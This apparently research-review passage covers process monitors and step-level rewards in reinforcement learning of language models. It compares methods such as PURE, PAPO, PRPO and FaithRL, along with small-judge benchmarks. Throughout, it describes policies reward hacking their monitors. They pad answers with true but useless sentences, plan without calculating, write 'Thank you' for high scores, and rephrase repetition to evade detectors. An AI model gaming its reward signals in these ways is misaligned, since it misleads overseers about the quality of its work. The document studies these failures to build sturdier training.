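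It is less clear that the check improved the reasoning itself. After training, 16.9% of the instruction-tuned model's solutions contained errors on facts the model had learned, down from 22.8% before any reinforcement learning. Plain GRPO might have removed many of the same errors. The share of consistent steps also rose during training, but this is weak evidence because the method rewards consistency, and because the share would also rise if the rollouts became more alike.

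### Checking the reasoning against a source text

If a question comes with a passage, a monitor can check whether the passage supports each sentence of the reasoning. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) first measured how often this support is missing. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter policy questions about news articles and used a 32-billion-parameter judge to evaluate its output. The article supported 67.4% of the answers, but only 6.0% of the chains of thought were free of unsupported sentences. During GRPO with an outcome reward, the answers became more faithful to the article, but the chains of thought became less faithful.

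Unsupported statements can matter even when the answer is right. GPT-5.2 wrote new questions based on the policy's unsupported statements, and the policy got 59.5% of them wrong. That figure overstates the danger, because each question was the hardest of five candidates.

FaithRL, a training method, uses a specialised detector instead of a process monitor. The detector, HHEM-2.1, is trained to spot statements that a source does not support. On 200 human-labelled responses, its precision was 86% and its recall was 83%. If the final answer is wrong, FaithRL gives the whole rollout a reward of −1. If the answer is right, each supported sentence gets +1 and each unsupported one −1, before other penalties. FaithRL also cuts a rollout at the first unsupported sentence and has the policy continue from there. The group then contains two versions with the same beginning, so the training algorithm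 can identify where they diverged.

Nie and colleagues also ran the method with Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model, in place of the detector, which makes this the closest test here of a small process monitor. The first number in each cell is the percentage of answers that the source supports. The second is accuracy, measured by word overlap with the reference answer. Both are averaged over five sets of questions.

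| Policy | Before training | GRPO | FaithRL with Qwen3-8B | FaithRL with HHEM-2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 76.4 / 60.5 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 76.1 / 62.1 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 83.4 / 67.4 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

With the specialised detector, all three policies became more faithful and more accurate. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, the 1.7-billion-parameter policy ended up less faithful and less accurate than before training, and the 0.6-billion-parameter policy did worse than with GRPO alone. Qwen3-8B helped the 1.5-billion-parameter policy a great deal, but GRPO alone had lowered that policy's accuracy, so the baseline was weak. Evidently, the fact that the task only requires comparing two texts does not guarantee that an 8-billion-parameter model can do it well enough.

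The sentence scores are also only part of the method. When Nie and colleagues removed the cutting and continuing, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's faithfulness fell from 79.8% to 67.2%, about where it had started. Its accuracy was still 54.3%, above the original 44.9%.

Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;*, dispensed with the answer key in the reward. Their method, called DRM, gives the whole chain of thought three scores:

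- Confidence is based on the probabilities that the policy assigned to its own words.
- For relevance, an 8-billion-parameter model rates how well the reasoning fits the question, any supplied documents and the final answer.
- Coherence is a 70-billion-parameter reward model's rating of the logic and general quality of the text.

DRM standardises the scores within each group and weights them 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, values the researchers chose on a validation set. They then used GRPO to train policies with 8 billion parameters. Across the eight benchmarks in their main comparison, a Qwen3 policy averaged 72.5% with DRM alone and 67.9% with an outcome reward. A Llama policy averaged 34.1% with DRM alone, 33.6% with an outcome reward and 36.7% with the two added together. So a reward can train a policy without an answer key, at least when a large judge supplies most of that reward.

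The small judge contributed little. In a separate test, the researchers sampled several solutions from the Llama policy and picked the one with the best score. Picking at random gave 67.2% accuracy, and picking by confidence alone did worse, at 65.4%. Relevance alone gave 72.3%, coherence alone 78.55%, and the weighted combination 78.57%. The 70-billion-parameter judge also rates general quality and is far larger than the policy, so much of the gain may come from things other than consistency.

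### Padding with true sentences

Rewarding supported sentences encourages the policy to write more of them. Nie and colleagues saw policies do this during training. In one example, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy had to determine whether the director of *Wild City* or *Codine* was born earlier. It repeatedly restated who had directed which film, adding each time that this "aligns with" the information provided. It mentioned both directors' birth dates once but never compared them. Nearly every sentence could pass a check against the source, but the reasoning did not answer the question.

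The researchers penalized sentences that provide no new information. A small embedding model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the method compares these lists to find the most similar earlier sentence. If the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the detector has approved the new sentence, the method subtracts 0.2 from that sentence's reward. The deduction grows by 0.2 each time the policy repeats the same earlier sentence, so the first repetition earns 0.8, the second 0.6 and the fifth nothing. The penalty never takes a true sentence's reward below zero, so even heavy repetition scores higher than an unsupported claim.

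A second penalty applies when the policy repeats sequences of words. For the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, removing this penalty lowered faithfulness from 79.8% to 74.1% and accuracy from 62.3% to 54.7%. Removing the penalty for uninformative sentences lowered them less, to 77.9% and 61.1%. Neither penalty measures whether a sentence helps answer the question, so a policy could still copy irrelevant facts from the passage, because each would be true and different from the last. Consistency checks are especially vulnerable to padding because a sentence that makes no new claim rarely contradicts anything.

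### A chain can be consistent and wrong

The main objection to these checks is that they can approve reasoning that is wrong from start to finish. Suppose the policy adds the boxes to the pencils: "4 + 12 = 16. 16 − 10 = 6. Answer: 6." The starting numbers come from the question, the arithmetic is correct, the second line follows from the first, and the answer matches the reasoning. If the other rollouts make the same mistake, they agree as well. A judge can catch the error only if it recognizes that four boxes of 12 call for multiplication, which takes more than comparing texts.

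An answer key limits how much a consistency check can reward wrong answers. FaithRL penalises the whole chain because 6 is wrong. SSC-GRPO only adjusts the size of an advantage that comes from the outcome reward, so if every rollout answers 6, there is no advantage to adjust. ACRE has less protection against this problem. When no rollout in a group finds the right answer, ACRE gives a bonus of 0.3 to those that give the same wrong answer twice and none to those that give two different wrong answers, so the update favours consistent mistakes. Huang and colleagues kept this bonus because accuracy on MMVU was 65.6% with it and 64.3% without it. They suggest that it steadies training.

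Moral questions often have no answer key. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a Google Gemma model, which they describe as 4B (4.5 billion effective parameters, 8 billion in total), to argue about dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments for each prompt, then judged which argument in every pair was better, with each pair presented in both orders. The reward combined the model's overall preferences with a length penalty. The researchers rewarded argument quality and measured consistency only afterwards.

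Training reduced how often reversing the order of the two options changed the model's verdict on ambiguous moral scenarios, from 14.3% of cases to 6.6%. The model became more consistent, but its judgement did not improve. When given the same conflict from each side in turn, it sided with whoever was telling the story in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before training. It accepted the user's framing of a problem more often, according to both its own scoring and that of a separate 31-billion-parameter judge. Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

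This result does not show what happens when a developer rewards consistency directly, and the moral of a fable is less clear-cut than the answer to a sum. The researchers also trained each version of the model only once, although two variants showed the same split between consistency and judgement. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a rise in consistency as a rise in correctness. Four examples in the prompt, without any training, cut the reversals even further, to 2.1%, but the model accepted the user's framing far more often.

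Training made the model's own verdicts steadier but made it less steady when judging arguments written by people. The order of the arguments changed its preference in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterwards. ACRE and SSC-GRPO also have the policy judge itself, so the quality of their checks could change during training. Hu and colleagues tested their judges' accuracy on the original models, so that test doesn't show how reliable the judges were by the end of training.

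## How do the scores enter the training update?

The simplest method adds the monitor's score to the outcome reward before GRPO compares the rollouts in a group. The developer chooses a weight, w, that sets how much the score counts:

reward = outcome + w × score

Suppose a policy attempts a problem four times and succeeds twice, and a monitor gives each attempt a single score between 0 and 1. With w = 0.5, the advantages change as follows.

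| Rollout | Outcome | Score | Advantage from outcome alone | Reward with score | Advantage with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | +1.00 | 1.45 | +1.15 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | +1.00 | 1.25 | +0.80 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | −1.00 | 0.40 | −0.71 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | −1.00 | 0.10 | −1.24 |

The update still favours both right answers, but it now favours A more than B and pushes D down harder than C. Any weight below 1 keeps every right answer ranked above every wrong one, but a wrong answer can still get a positive advantage. For example, if a group has one right rollout that scores 0 and three wrong rollouts that score 1, 0 and 0, the rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The wrong rollout that scored 1 then gets an advantage of +0.30.

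A monitor that only predicts whether a rollout's answer is right adds nothing here, however accurate it is, because the answer key already provides that information. If it gave both right rollouts 0.9 and both wrong ones 0.2, the rewards would be 1.45, 1.45, 0.10 and 0.10, and the advantages would return to exactly +1 and −1. The monitor contributes only when it gives different scores to rollouts with the same outcome.

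### When every rollout has the same outcome

Now suppose all four rollouts fail on a harder problem but get the same monitor scores as before. With the outcome reward alone, every rollout has an advantage of zero. Adding the monitor score changes the advantages to +1.10, −0.37, +0.73 and −1.46. The update now strongly reinforces rollout C, a wrong answer that it discouraged in the mixed group.

The weight makes no difference to these numbers. If every outcome equals c, the reward of rollout i is c + w × s_i, where s_i is its score. Subtracting the group mean removes c, and dividing by the standard deviation removes w:

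A_i = w(s_i − mean of s) / (w × sd of s) = (s_i − mean of s) / sd of s

In a tied group, the monitor's scores alone determine the update, and they have the same influence at any positive weight w. If a developer who distrusts the monitor sets w to 0.01, the monitor will have almost no influence in mixed groups, but in tied groups it will have as much as it would with a weight of 1.

Groups whose rollouts are all right or all wrong can make up a large part of training. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with an outcome reward and found that about 40% of the samples had zero advantage early on and 69% by the end. Adding a monitor would put those samples to use, which is one of the main attractions of the method, but the answer key would give no protection against the monitor's errors on them. The risk is greater when every rollout is wrong, because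 the update then has to reinforce some of the wrong solutions, whereas a bad monitor in an all-right group can only favour worse right solutions over better ones.

A developer can restore the weight's effect in several ways. DM-PRM standardises the scores before applying the weight, so standardisation doesn't cancel it. Some versions of GRPO subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation. In the failed group, with w = 0.5, the advantages would then be +0.15, −0.05, +0.10 and −0.20. A developer can also set a minimum value for the divisor. With a minimum of 0.1 and w = 0.01, the largest advantage in the failed group has an absolute value of 0.04.

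The opposite case is a monitor that gives every rollout in a group the same score, k. Each reward and the group mean rise by w × k, and the standard deviation doesn't change, so the advantages are the same as they would be without the monitor. This holds even if k differs between problems. Under GRPO, a monitor that approves everything therefore wastes compute but does no other harm.

### Combining the scores of several steps

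A monitor that scores steps returns several numbers per rollout, and the developer has to decide how to combine them. For example, one solution might have three steps that score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, while another has two steps that both score 0.8.

| Rule | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Mean | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.08 | 0.64 |
| Minimum | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Only the sum ranks the solution with the bad step higher, because that solution has one more step. The sum also rewards padding. If the policy adds a line to the second solution that restates the question and scores 0.8, the sum rises to 2.4. The mean is less vulnerable to padding, but an added step that scores 0.9 would still raise the first solution's mean from 0.63 to 0.70. Under the product, every step that scores below 1 lowers the reward, which gives the policy an incentive to write fewer steps.

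When a solution's reward is its lowest step score, padding the solution with extra steps can't raise the reward, but a single false alarm can give a sound solution a low one. If a monitor wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, a flawless ten-step solution has about a 40% chance of containing at least one rejected step.

The choice also affects how much credit each step receives. Standard reinforcement learning rates an action by its return, the sum of all rewards from that point on. In the three-step solution, the returns are 1.9, 1.0 and 0.1. The first two steps both scored 0.9, but the first gets nearly twice the credit of the second because more steps follow it.

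### PURE: crediting a solution by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) blames summing step scores for much of the reward hacking seen with process rewards. Its method, PURE, replaces the sum with the minimum. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score as its return, and every later step gets zero.

In practice PURE keeps the usual sum but first changes the scores:

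new score_i = score_i × e^(−score_i / T) / Σ_j e^(−score_j / T)

The fraction gives low scores a large share of the weight, and a small T strengthens this effect. With T = 0.1, the value used in training, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.0999, which sum to almost exactly the minimum score. The scorer is a trained PRM with 7 billion parameters that gives wrong steps negative scores. A monitor whose scores run from 0 to 1 would need centring first, because steps after the worst one would otherwise get a return of about zero, which is lower than the worst step's return.

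In one example from training, a policy wrote three planning steps and then six calculation steps, some of them wrong. Under the sum, the planning steps had advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while all six calculation steps had negative advantages. The update therefore taught the policy to plan and not to calculate. Under the minimum, all nine advantages were negative, and the first wrong step had the largest, at −0.32.

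Cheng and colleagues trained three policies on about 8,000 maths problems. The process-only runs used no answers, and the outcome-only runs used all of them. The combined runs had answers for a random tenth of the problems and relied on the PRM for the rest. The table gives each run's average accuracy (%) on five maths benchmarks at its best checkpoint.

| Policy | Before training | Process reward only | Outcome reward only | Both |
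|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

(The paper prints 49.3 for the process-only run of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but its five benchmark scores average 48.3.)

Process rewards alone did about as well as outcome rewards, and runs that used the PRM needed only around 30% of the training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Combining the two rewards did best for all three policies, despite using a tenth of the answers. The five-point lead for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because about nine-tenths of it comes from AMC23, a test of 40 problems, where the combined run solved 33 and the outcome-only run 24. The leads for the other two policies, 3.8 and 2.7 points, are smaller but depend less on any one benchmark.

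Training collapsed at training step 25 when the scores for the reasoning steps were combined by sum instead of by minimum, whether or not a tenth of the problems also had an outcome reward. By training step 80, the average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter maths policy had fallen to about 30%, well below where it started.

Taking the minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In the process-only run of that policy, the PRM's scores kept rising after step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The same thing happened in every process-only experiment. The table doesn't show this because it reports the best checkpoint. A developer without correct answers to check against would have had no obvious way to know when to stop training.

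Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking:

- The policy plans but never solves. Asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven headed steps about which identities to use and never calculated a value. This came from the sum.
- The policy writes the whole solution as one step. An early version of the method subtracted the average step reward from every step, so a solution with more steps lost more. The software started a new step at each blank line, and the policy stopped writing blank lines.
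- The policy writes nothing relevant. It answers "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all, and the PRM gives a high score.

The last kind ended the process-only runs. A PRM of this type scores each step from left to right without access to later steps, so it rates a polite opening as acceptable even if no solution follows. A prompted monitor has the same weakness if its prompt contains only the problem, the earlier steps and the new step. Showing the monitor the complete rollout would fix this fault, but would also let the final result influence the scores of earlier steps.

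Training could collapse even with some answers available. When the researchers doubled the process reward in a combined run, the policy began to produce long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and the PRM's training data contained no such text. Accuracy collapsed within five updates after these solutions first appeared. Giving them an outcome reward of zero didn't help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

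### PAPO: comparing the reasoning only among right answers

Tan and colleagues also found that training collapsed when they used a process reward alone. Their judge was GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose 20-billion-parameter model that is too large to count as a process monitor here. It scored each complete solution 0, 0.5 or 1, using a reference solution for comparison. The 7-billion-parameter policy reached 44.0% accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, in the first 300 steps. Its solutions then grew longer while accuracy stalled and began to fall. Between steps 600 and 700, accuracy dropped from 29.6% to 2.4%, even as the judge's scores rose to the maximum.

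According to the researchers, the judge gave higher marks to solutions that looked thorough, and GRPO turned those marks into large advantages. The policy's later output supports this. On one number theory problem, all three sampled solutions began properly, then drifted into the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors and gave its answer, 2. The judge evidently rewarded text like this even with the reference solution in the prompt.

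An obvious repair is to multiply the outcome by the score, so that a wrong answer always earns zero. That prevented the collapse, but accuracy peaked at 46.7%, against 46.3% for the outcome reward alone. PAPO instead calculates two advantages and adds them. The outcome advantage is the usual one. The process advantage compares each right solution only with the other right solutions in its group:

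process advantage = (score − mean score of right solutions) / sd of those scores

It is zero for wrong solutions, and for every solution if the group contains fewer than two right ones. In the mixed group of four rollouts, the two methods give these advantages:

| Rollout | Outcome | Score | Multiplication | PAPO: outcome part | PAPO: process part | PAPO: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | +1.46 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
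| B | 1 | 0.5 | +0.40 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | −0.93 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 0.2 | −0.93 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Under PAPO, a correct answer with relatively poor reasoning gets zero advantage in this group, and it can get a negative advantage in others. If all four rollouts fail, both parts of the advantage are zero, so the monitor's scores can't make the update favor one wrong solution over another.

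On OlympiadBench, PAPO raised the 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy to 51.3%. The outcome-only run peaked at 46.3% and fell to 43.0% by the end. Policies with 3 and 14 billion parameters gained 3.3 and 5.5 points, and a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a variant of GRPO gained 6.1. Accuracy was 49.6% when scores were compared across the whole group, with wrong solutions counted as zero. In the example, this comparison would add the multiplication column to the outcome advantage, and much of the process signal would then repeat the difference between right and wrong solutions.

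The gains are consistent, but the explanation for them is only partly convincing. Tan and colleagues say that multiplication fails partly because it provides almost no signal when every solution in a group is right and the scores are similar. But in such a group, multiplying by an outcome of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, and standardising them gives the same advantages as PAPO. The two methods also agree when every solution is wrong, so PAPO's better results must come from mixed groups, where it separates the right solutions more sharply than multiplication does. The researchers tried only one judge, which was larger than every policy, so the results don't show whether a small monitor's scores would be good enough.

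PAPO's formula can also exaggerate small differences in score. When a group contains two correct solutions with different scores, their process advantages are always +1 and −1, even if the scores are 0.51 and 0.50. GPT-OSS-20B could give only three different scores, so it never made distinctions that fine. A small monitor could make the problem worse if it reads its scores from logits, because it would then make such distinctions constantly.

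### PRPO: measuring scores against a fixed scale

Comparing scores with a fixed scale keeps small differences small. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, calculate the advantage of each token from the score of its step and the outcome of its rollout:

advantage = (step score − 0.5) / 0.289 + (outcome − group mean outcome)

The numbers 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of values spread evenly between 0 and 1. They stay the same throughout training, whatever scores the rollouts receive. On this scale, scores of 1.00 and 0.98 differ by only 0.07.

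The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on process advantages alone, and it ended up writing short, meaningless strings. They suggest that when early steps score below average, the update makes the policy less likely to write them, and therefore less likely to reach the good steps that come later. Stopping early then becomes the easiest way to avoid negative advantages. PRPO adds the outcome term to every token in the rollout, so a right answer can compensate for a low-scoring but necessary step.

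Their experiments use +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, before a length penalty. If each of the four rollouts were a single step, the advantages would be +2.38, +1.00, +0.04 and −2.04. Training would slightly reinforce rollout C although its answer is wrong. This is partly intended, since a failed solution can contain good steps, but the method gives the monitor more influence than PAPO does.

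A fixed scale also removes the protection against a monitor that approves everything. GRPO would cancel a constant score, but with a fixed scale, if every step scores 0.9, each token gets an extra +1.38. In a group with as many right answers as wrong ones, the wrong ones then have an advantage of +0.38, so the update makes them more likely. Small judges that tend to approve steps could therefore do more damage with a fixed scale, unless the developer calibrates them first.

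Ding and colleagues report these accuracies on 500 problems from MATH, with a trained 7-billion-parameter PRM as the scorer:

| Training method | 1.5B policy | 7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 61.2 | 69.8 |
| Outcome plus average step score | 64.0 | 71.0 |
| PURE | 64.2 | 71.4 |
| GRPO with PRPO | 64.4 | 72.0 |

Each problem is worth 0.2 points, so PRPO solved one more problem than PURE with the smaller policy and three more with the larger one. PRPO's gain over GRPO is bigger, but the GRPO baseline looks weak. Cheng and colleagues measured 61.4% for the same 1.5-billion-parameter model before any training and 74.2% after training with an outcome reward. Different test settings may explain some of the gap between the baseline and these results.

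In one ablation, the researchers took the mean and standard deviation from the current rollouts instead of using the fixed scale. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy reached 64.0% but fell to nearly zero from the sixth pass through the data. They believe that once most steps are good, a sound step with a slightly lower score becomes an outlier and gets a very large negative advantage.

The position of the step boundaries mattered even more. PRPO divides a solution at up to five points where the policy was most uncertain about the next token. With the same scorer and formula, dividing it into equal lengths instead reduced accuracy to 29.8%, and dividing it at random reduced it to 2.4%. The researchers suggest that badly placed boundaries put right and wrong reasoning in the same segment, which then receives a single score.

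### SophiaVL-R1: reducing the weight of doubtful scores

Instead of changing the comparison, a developer can reduce the weight when the scores look unreliable. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SophiaVL-R1*, a different team from the one behind DM-PRM, did this for a 7-billion-parameter policy that answers questions about images. Their scorer has 3 billion parameters and rates the reasoning as a whole from 0 to 1. They trained it on about 157,000 responses that a 72-billion-parameter model had scored. The reward is

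reward = outcome + trust × 0.3 × e^(−step / total steps) × score

The trust weight depends on the average scores of right and wrong solutions in the same group. It is 1 if the right ones average at least as high as the wrong ones, and e^(average of right − average of wrong) otherwise. In the four-rollout example, the averages are 0.7 for right and 0.5 for wrong, so the weight is 1. If the right answers had scored 0.5 and 0.2 and the wrong ones 0.9 and 0.8, the weight would be e^(0.35 − 0.85) ≈ 0.61. A separate exponential term reduces the monitor's weight as training proceeds, on the assumption that the outcome reward becomes the more reliable signal.

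The ablations compare accuracy on three benchmarks of questions about images. MathVista and MathVerse test mathematics, and MMMU covers many academic subjects.

| Reward | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 69.9 | 45.3 | 58.0 |
| Trained scorer, constant weight | 67.4 | 46.3 | 56.7 |
| Trained scorer, weight decreases over time | 70.2 | 47.8 | 60.0 |
| Trained scorer, both safeguards | 71.3 | 48.8 | 61.3 |
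| Untrained scorer, both safeguards | 68.4 | 47.9 | 57.0 |

Adding the score at a constant weight made the policy worse on two of the three benchmarks, and the safeguards turned the loss into a gain. The last row, the most relevant to process monitors, uses an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model that was not trained as a scorer. It did worse than the outcome reward on MathVista and MMMU, and the researchers judge it roughly equal to plain GRPO overall. In this case, the safeguards did not make up for the scorer's lack of training.

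Both safeguards also have limited effect. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so trust can't fall below 0.37, even if the monitor gives every wrong solution 1 and every right solution 0. The decreasing weight ends at 37% of its starting value. When all the solutions in a group have the same outcome, neither safeguard has any effect, because each multiplies the whole group's scores by the same number, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. The monitor therefore has as much influence on those groups at the end of training as at the start.

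The trust weight also measures the wrong skill for this purpose: whether the monitor scores right answers higher than wrong ones, a distinction the answer key already provides. A monitor could do this perfectly and still rank the correct solutions in random order.

### GRPO already gives steps different credit

One theoretical objection to adding any process reward is that GRPO with an outcome reward already contains a kind of process reward. Sullivan (2025) proves this in *GRPO Is Secretly a Process Reward Model*. The proof depends on rollouts that begin with identical text.

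Suppose rollouts A and C start with the same sentence and then diverge. A is right and has an advantage of +1, while C is wrong and has an advantage of −1. The update raises the probability of the shared sentence once and lowers it once by the same amount, so the two changes cancel. If A had shared the sentence with B instead, which also has a positive advantage, both changes would have raised its probability. In general, the net effect on a shared passage is the same as if each copy had the average advantage of all the rollouts that contain it. That average estimates how often the passage leads to a right answer, which *Math-Shepherd* also measures by sampling continuations.

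The proof assumes that each batch of rollouts produces a single update that weights every token equally. It also requires rollouts in a group to share openings, which was common. In a training run with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and groups of six, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no partial overlap of this kind. With groups of 36, all 1,100 had some. The shared portion grew as the policy improved and its solutions became more alike.

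Sullivan also found a flaw in this hidden process reward. A passage that appears in five rollouts contributes to the update five times, so the probabilities of common openings change much faster than those of rare ones. Dividing each contribution by the number of rollouts that share the passage raised the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's average on five benchmarks from 48.4% to 55.8% in one setting and from 53.9% to 57.4% in another. The untrained model scored 51.8%, so GRPO without this correction had made it worse in the first setting. A 1-billion-parameter Llama policy improved from 8.4% to 10.0% in one setting and fell slightly in the other.

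Sullivan concludes that these results cast doubt on the value of dedicated PRMs. The experiments don't test that directly, because none of them compares the method with a PRM or a monitor. But the proof does weaken the case for a monitor that only estimates how likely the policy is to succeed from a given step, because GRPO already gets some of that information from the answer key without extra computation. This is compatible with Setlur and colleagues' finding that measuring progress with the policy itself adds nothing to the outcome reward.

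However, the hidden reward depends on exact repetition, so two rollouts that express the same step in different words share nothing after the first word that differs. Once a rollout has separated from all the others, every remaining token gets the same advantage, however many steps are left. In a tied group, every passage has the same average outcome as the group, so the hidden reward is zero throughout. Like the answer key, the hidden reward also misses errors that still lead to the right answer, such as the two cancelling slips in the pencil problem, which an accurate monitor could catch.

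## How accurate are small models as judges of reasoning, and does a larger judge train a better policy?

Small general-purpose models are poor at finding errors in mathematical reasoning unaided. On the standard test in December 2024, the best prompted model of 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 32.6 out of 100, while a 72-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 61.2. Light fine-tuning closes much of that gap, but the model is then a trained PRM. When judges are used to train a policy, their size has mattered less than one would expect from these scores. Three teams compared judges of different sizes, and policies trained with judges of 3 to 7 billion parameters came close to those trained with judges of 20 to 32 billion. But every small judge had either a checklist for each question or special training, so the comparisons don't show how well a small judge would do without that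 help.

### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench gives a judge a maths problem and a solution divided into numbered steps. The judge must name the earliest step that contains an error, or report that there is none. Steps after the first error don't count, because it is hard to say whether sound algebra on a wrong number is correct.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics located the errors with the help of a reference solution. Each label required three annotators to agree, and the researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because no three of five annotators agreed. The unclear cases that a monitor meets in training are probably harder to judge than those in the benchmark.

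The labels also show that, among solutions with a right final answer, the share with at least one wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A reward based only on the final answer would miss these errors, so a monitor would have to catch them.

The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. One is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names the right step, and the other is the share of correct solutions that it accepts:

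F1 = 2 × flawed × correct / (flawed + correct)

On GSM8K, the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.6% and 33.2%, for an F1 of 36.5. A judge that approves everything or rejects everything gets an F1 of 0. The table shows F1 averaged over the four sets. For each prompted open model, the result is a majority vote over eight verdicts.

| Judge | Parameters | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, prompted | 8B | 5.1 |
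| Qwen2.5, prompted | 7B | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 14B | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 32B | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5, prompted | 72B | 61.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, prompted | 32B | 71.5 |
| OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, prompted | not published | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, prompted | 7B | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, fine-tuned on PRM800K | 7B | 56.5 |
| *Math-Shepherd*'s trained PRM | 7B | 31.5 |

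These models are old, so the pattern in their scores is more useful than the scores themselves. Within the Qwen2.5 family, most of the improvement came between 7 and 14 billion parameters, and a model trained to reason at length did better than an ordinary model more than twice its size.

Small judges also failed in opposite ways. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B located the error in 41.9% of flawed solutions but accepted only 2.7% of correct ones, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 96.8% of correct solutions but located the error in only 14.8% of flawed ones. In GRPO, a judge that approves nearly everything would have little effect. Rejecting nearly everything is more dangerous if the judge's scores depend on which step it marks as wrong, because a correct solution has no wrong step to find.

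Voting over several verdicts, a common remedy for unreliable judges, had mixed effects on small ones. QwQ-32B-Preview's average score over the four sets rose from 49.1 with a single verdict to 71.5 with eight. Four of the six prompted models with 7 or 8 billion parameters also improved, but none of those four reached 20. The other two got worse, with Qwen2.5-7B, the best of the six, falling from 36.8 to 32.6 and Llama-3.1-8B from 14.1 to 5.1. Voting selects the judge's most frequent verdict, so it amplifies a mistake that the judge makes more than half the time. *CAPO*'s method of voting over several critiques may therefore help one small judge and harm another.

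Fine-tuning made far more difference. Zheng and colleagues removed the benchmark's problems from PRM800K and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining human labels, which raised its average from 19.9 to 56.5. Xiong and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter judge, trained with reinforcement learning, later reached 60.5. *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM was trained on labels from sampled continuations instead of human labels, and its score fell from 47.9 on GSM8K to 23.8 on Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues note that labels produced this way become less reliable as problems get harder.

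### Judging an agent's actions

When a policy uses tools, the judge can read what each action did, which might make its task easier. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 trajectories from agents that searched the web, called programming interfaces or handled customer requests. People labelled 8,509 steps as +1 for a correct step that makes progress, 0 for a harmless one that achieves little, or −1 for a mistake. After a mistake, every step that depends on it also counts as −1 until the agent corrects it. Two annotators working separately agreed on 89.1% of steps.

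Step accuracy is the share of step labels that the judge matches. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the judge finds the first step labeled −1, or correctly reports that there is none.

| Judge | Step accuracy (%) | First-error accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.3 | 37.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.3 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, July 2025 version | 58.9 | 44.4 |
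| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 63.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, July 2025 version, reasoning first | 68.5 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, reasoning first | 81.6 | 65.8 |

The small models' results are worse than they look. The benchmark's step counts and label shares imply that about 63% of all steps are labeled +1, so a judge that approved every step would have a step accuracy of about 63%. Qwen3-8B scores below that when it doesn't reason first and only matches it when it does. It can distinguish good steps from bad ones to some extent, but it misjudges so many good steps that its overall accuracy is no better than that of a judge that approves everything.

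Harder tasks also reduce small judges' accuracy more. Qwen3-4B's step accuracy dropped from 58.6% on HotpotQA, which asks questions that take a few searches of Wikipedia, to 35.8% on GAIA, which needs longer research. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, without extended reasoning, dropped only from 76.7% to 73.8%.

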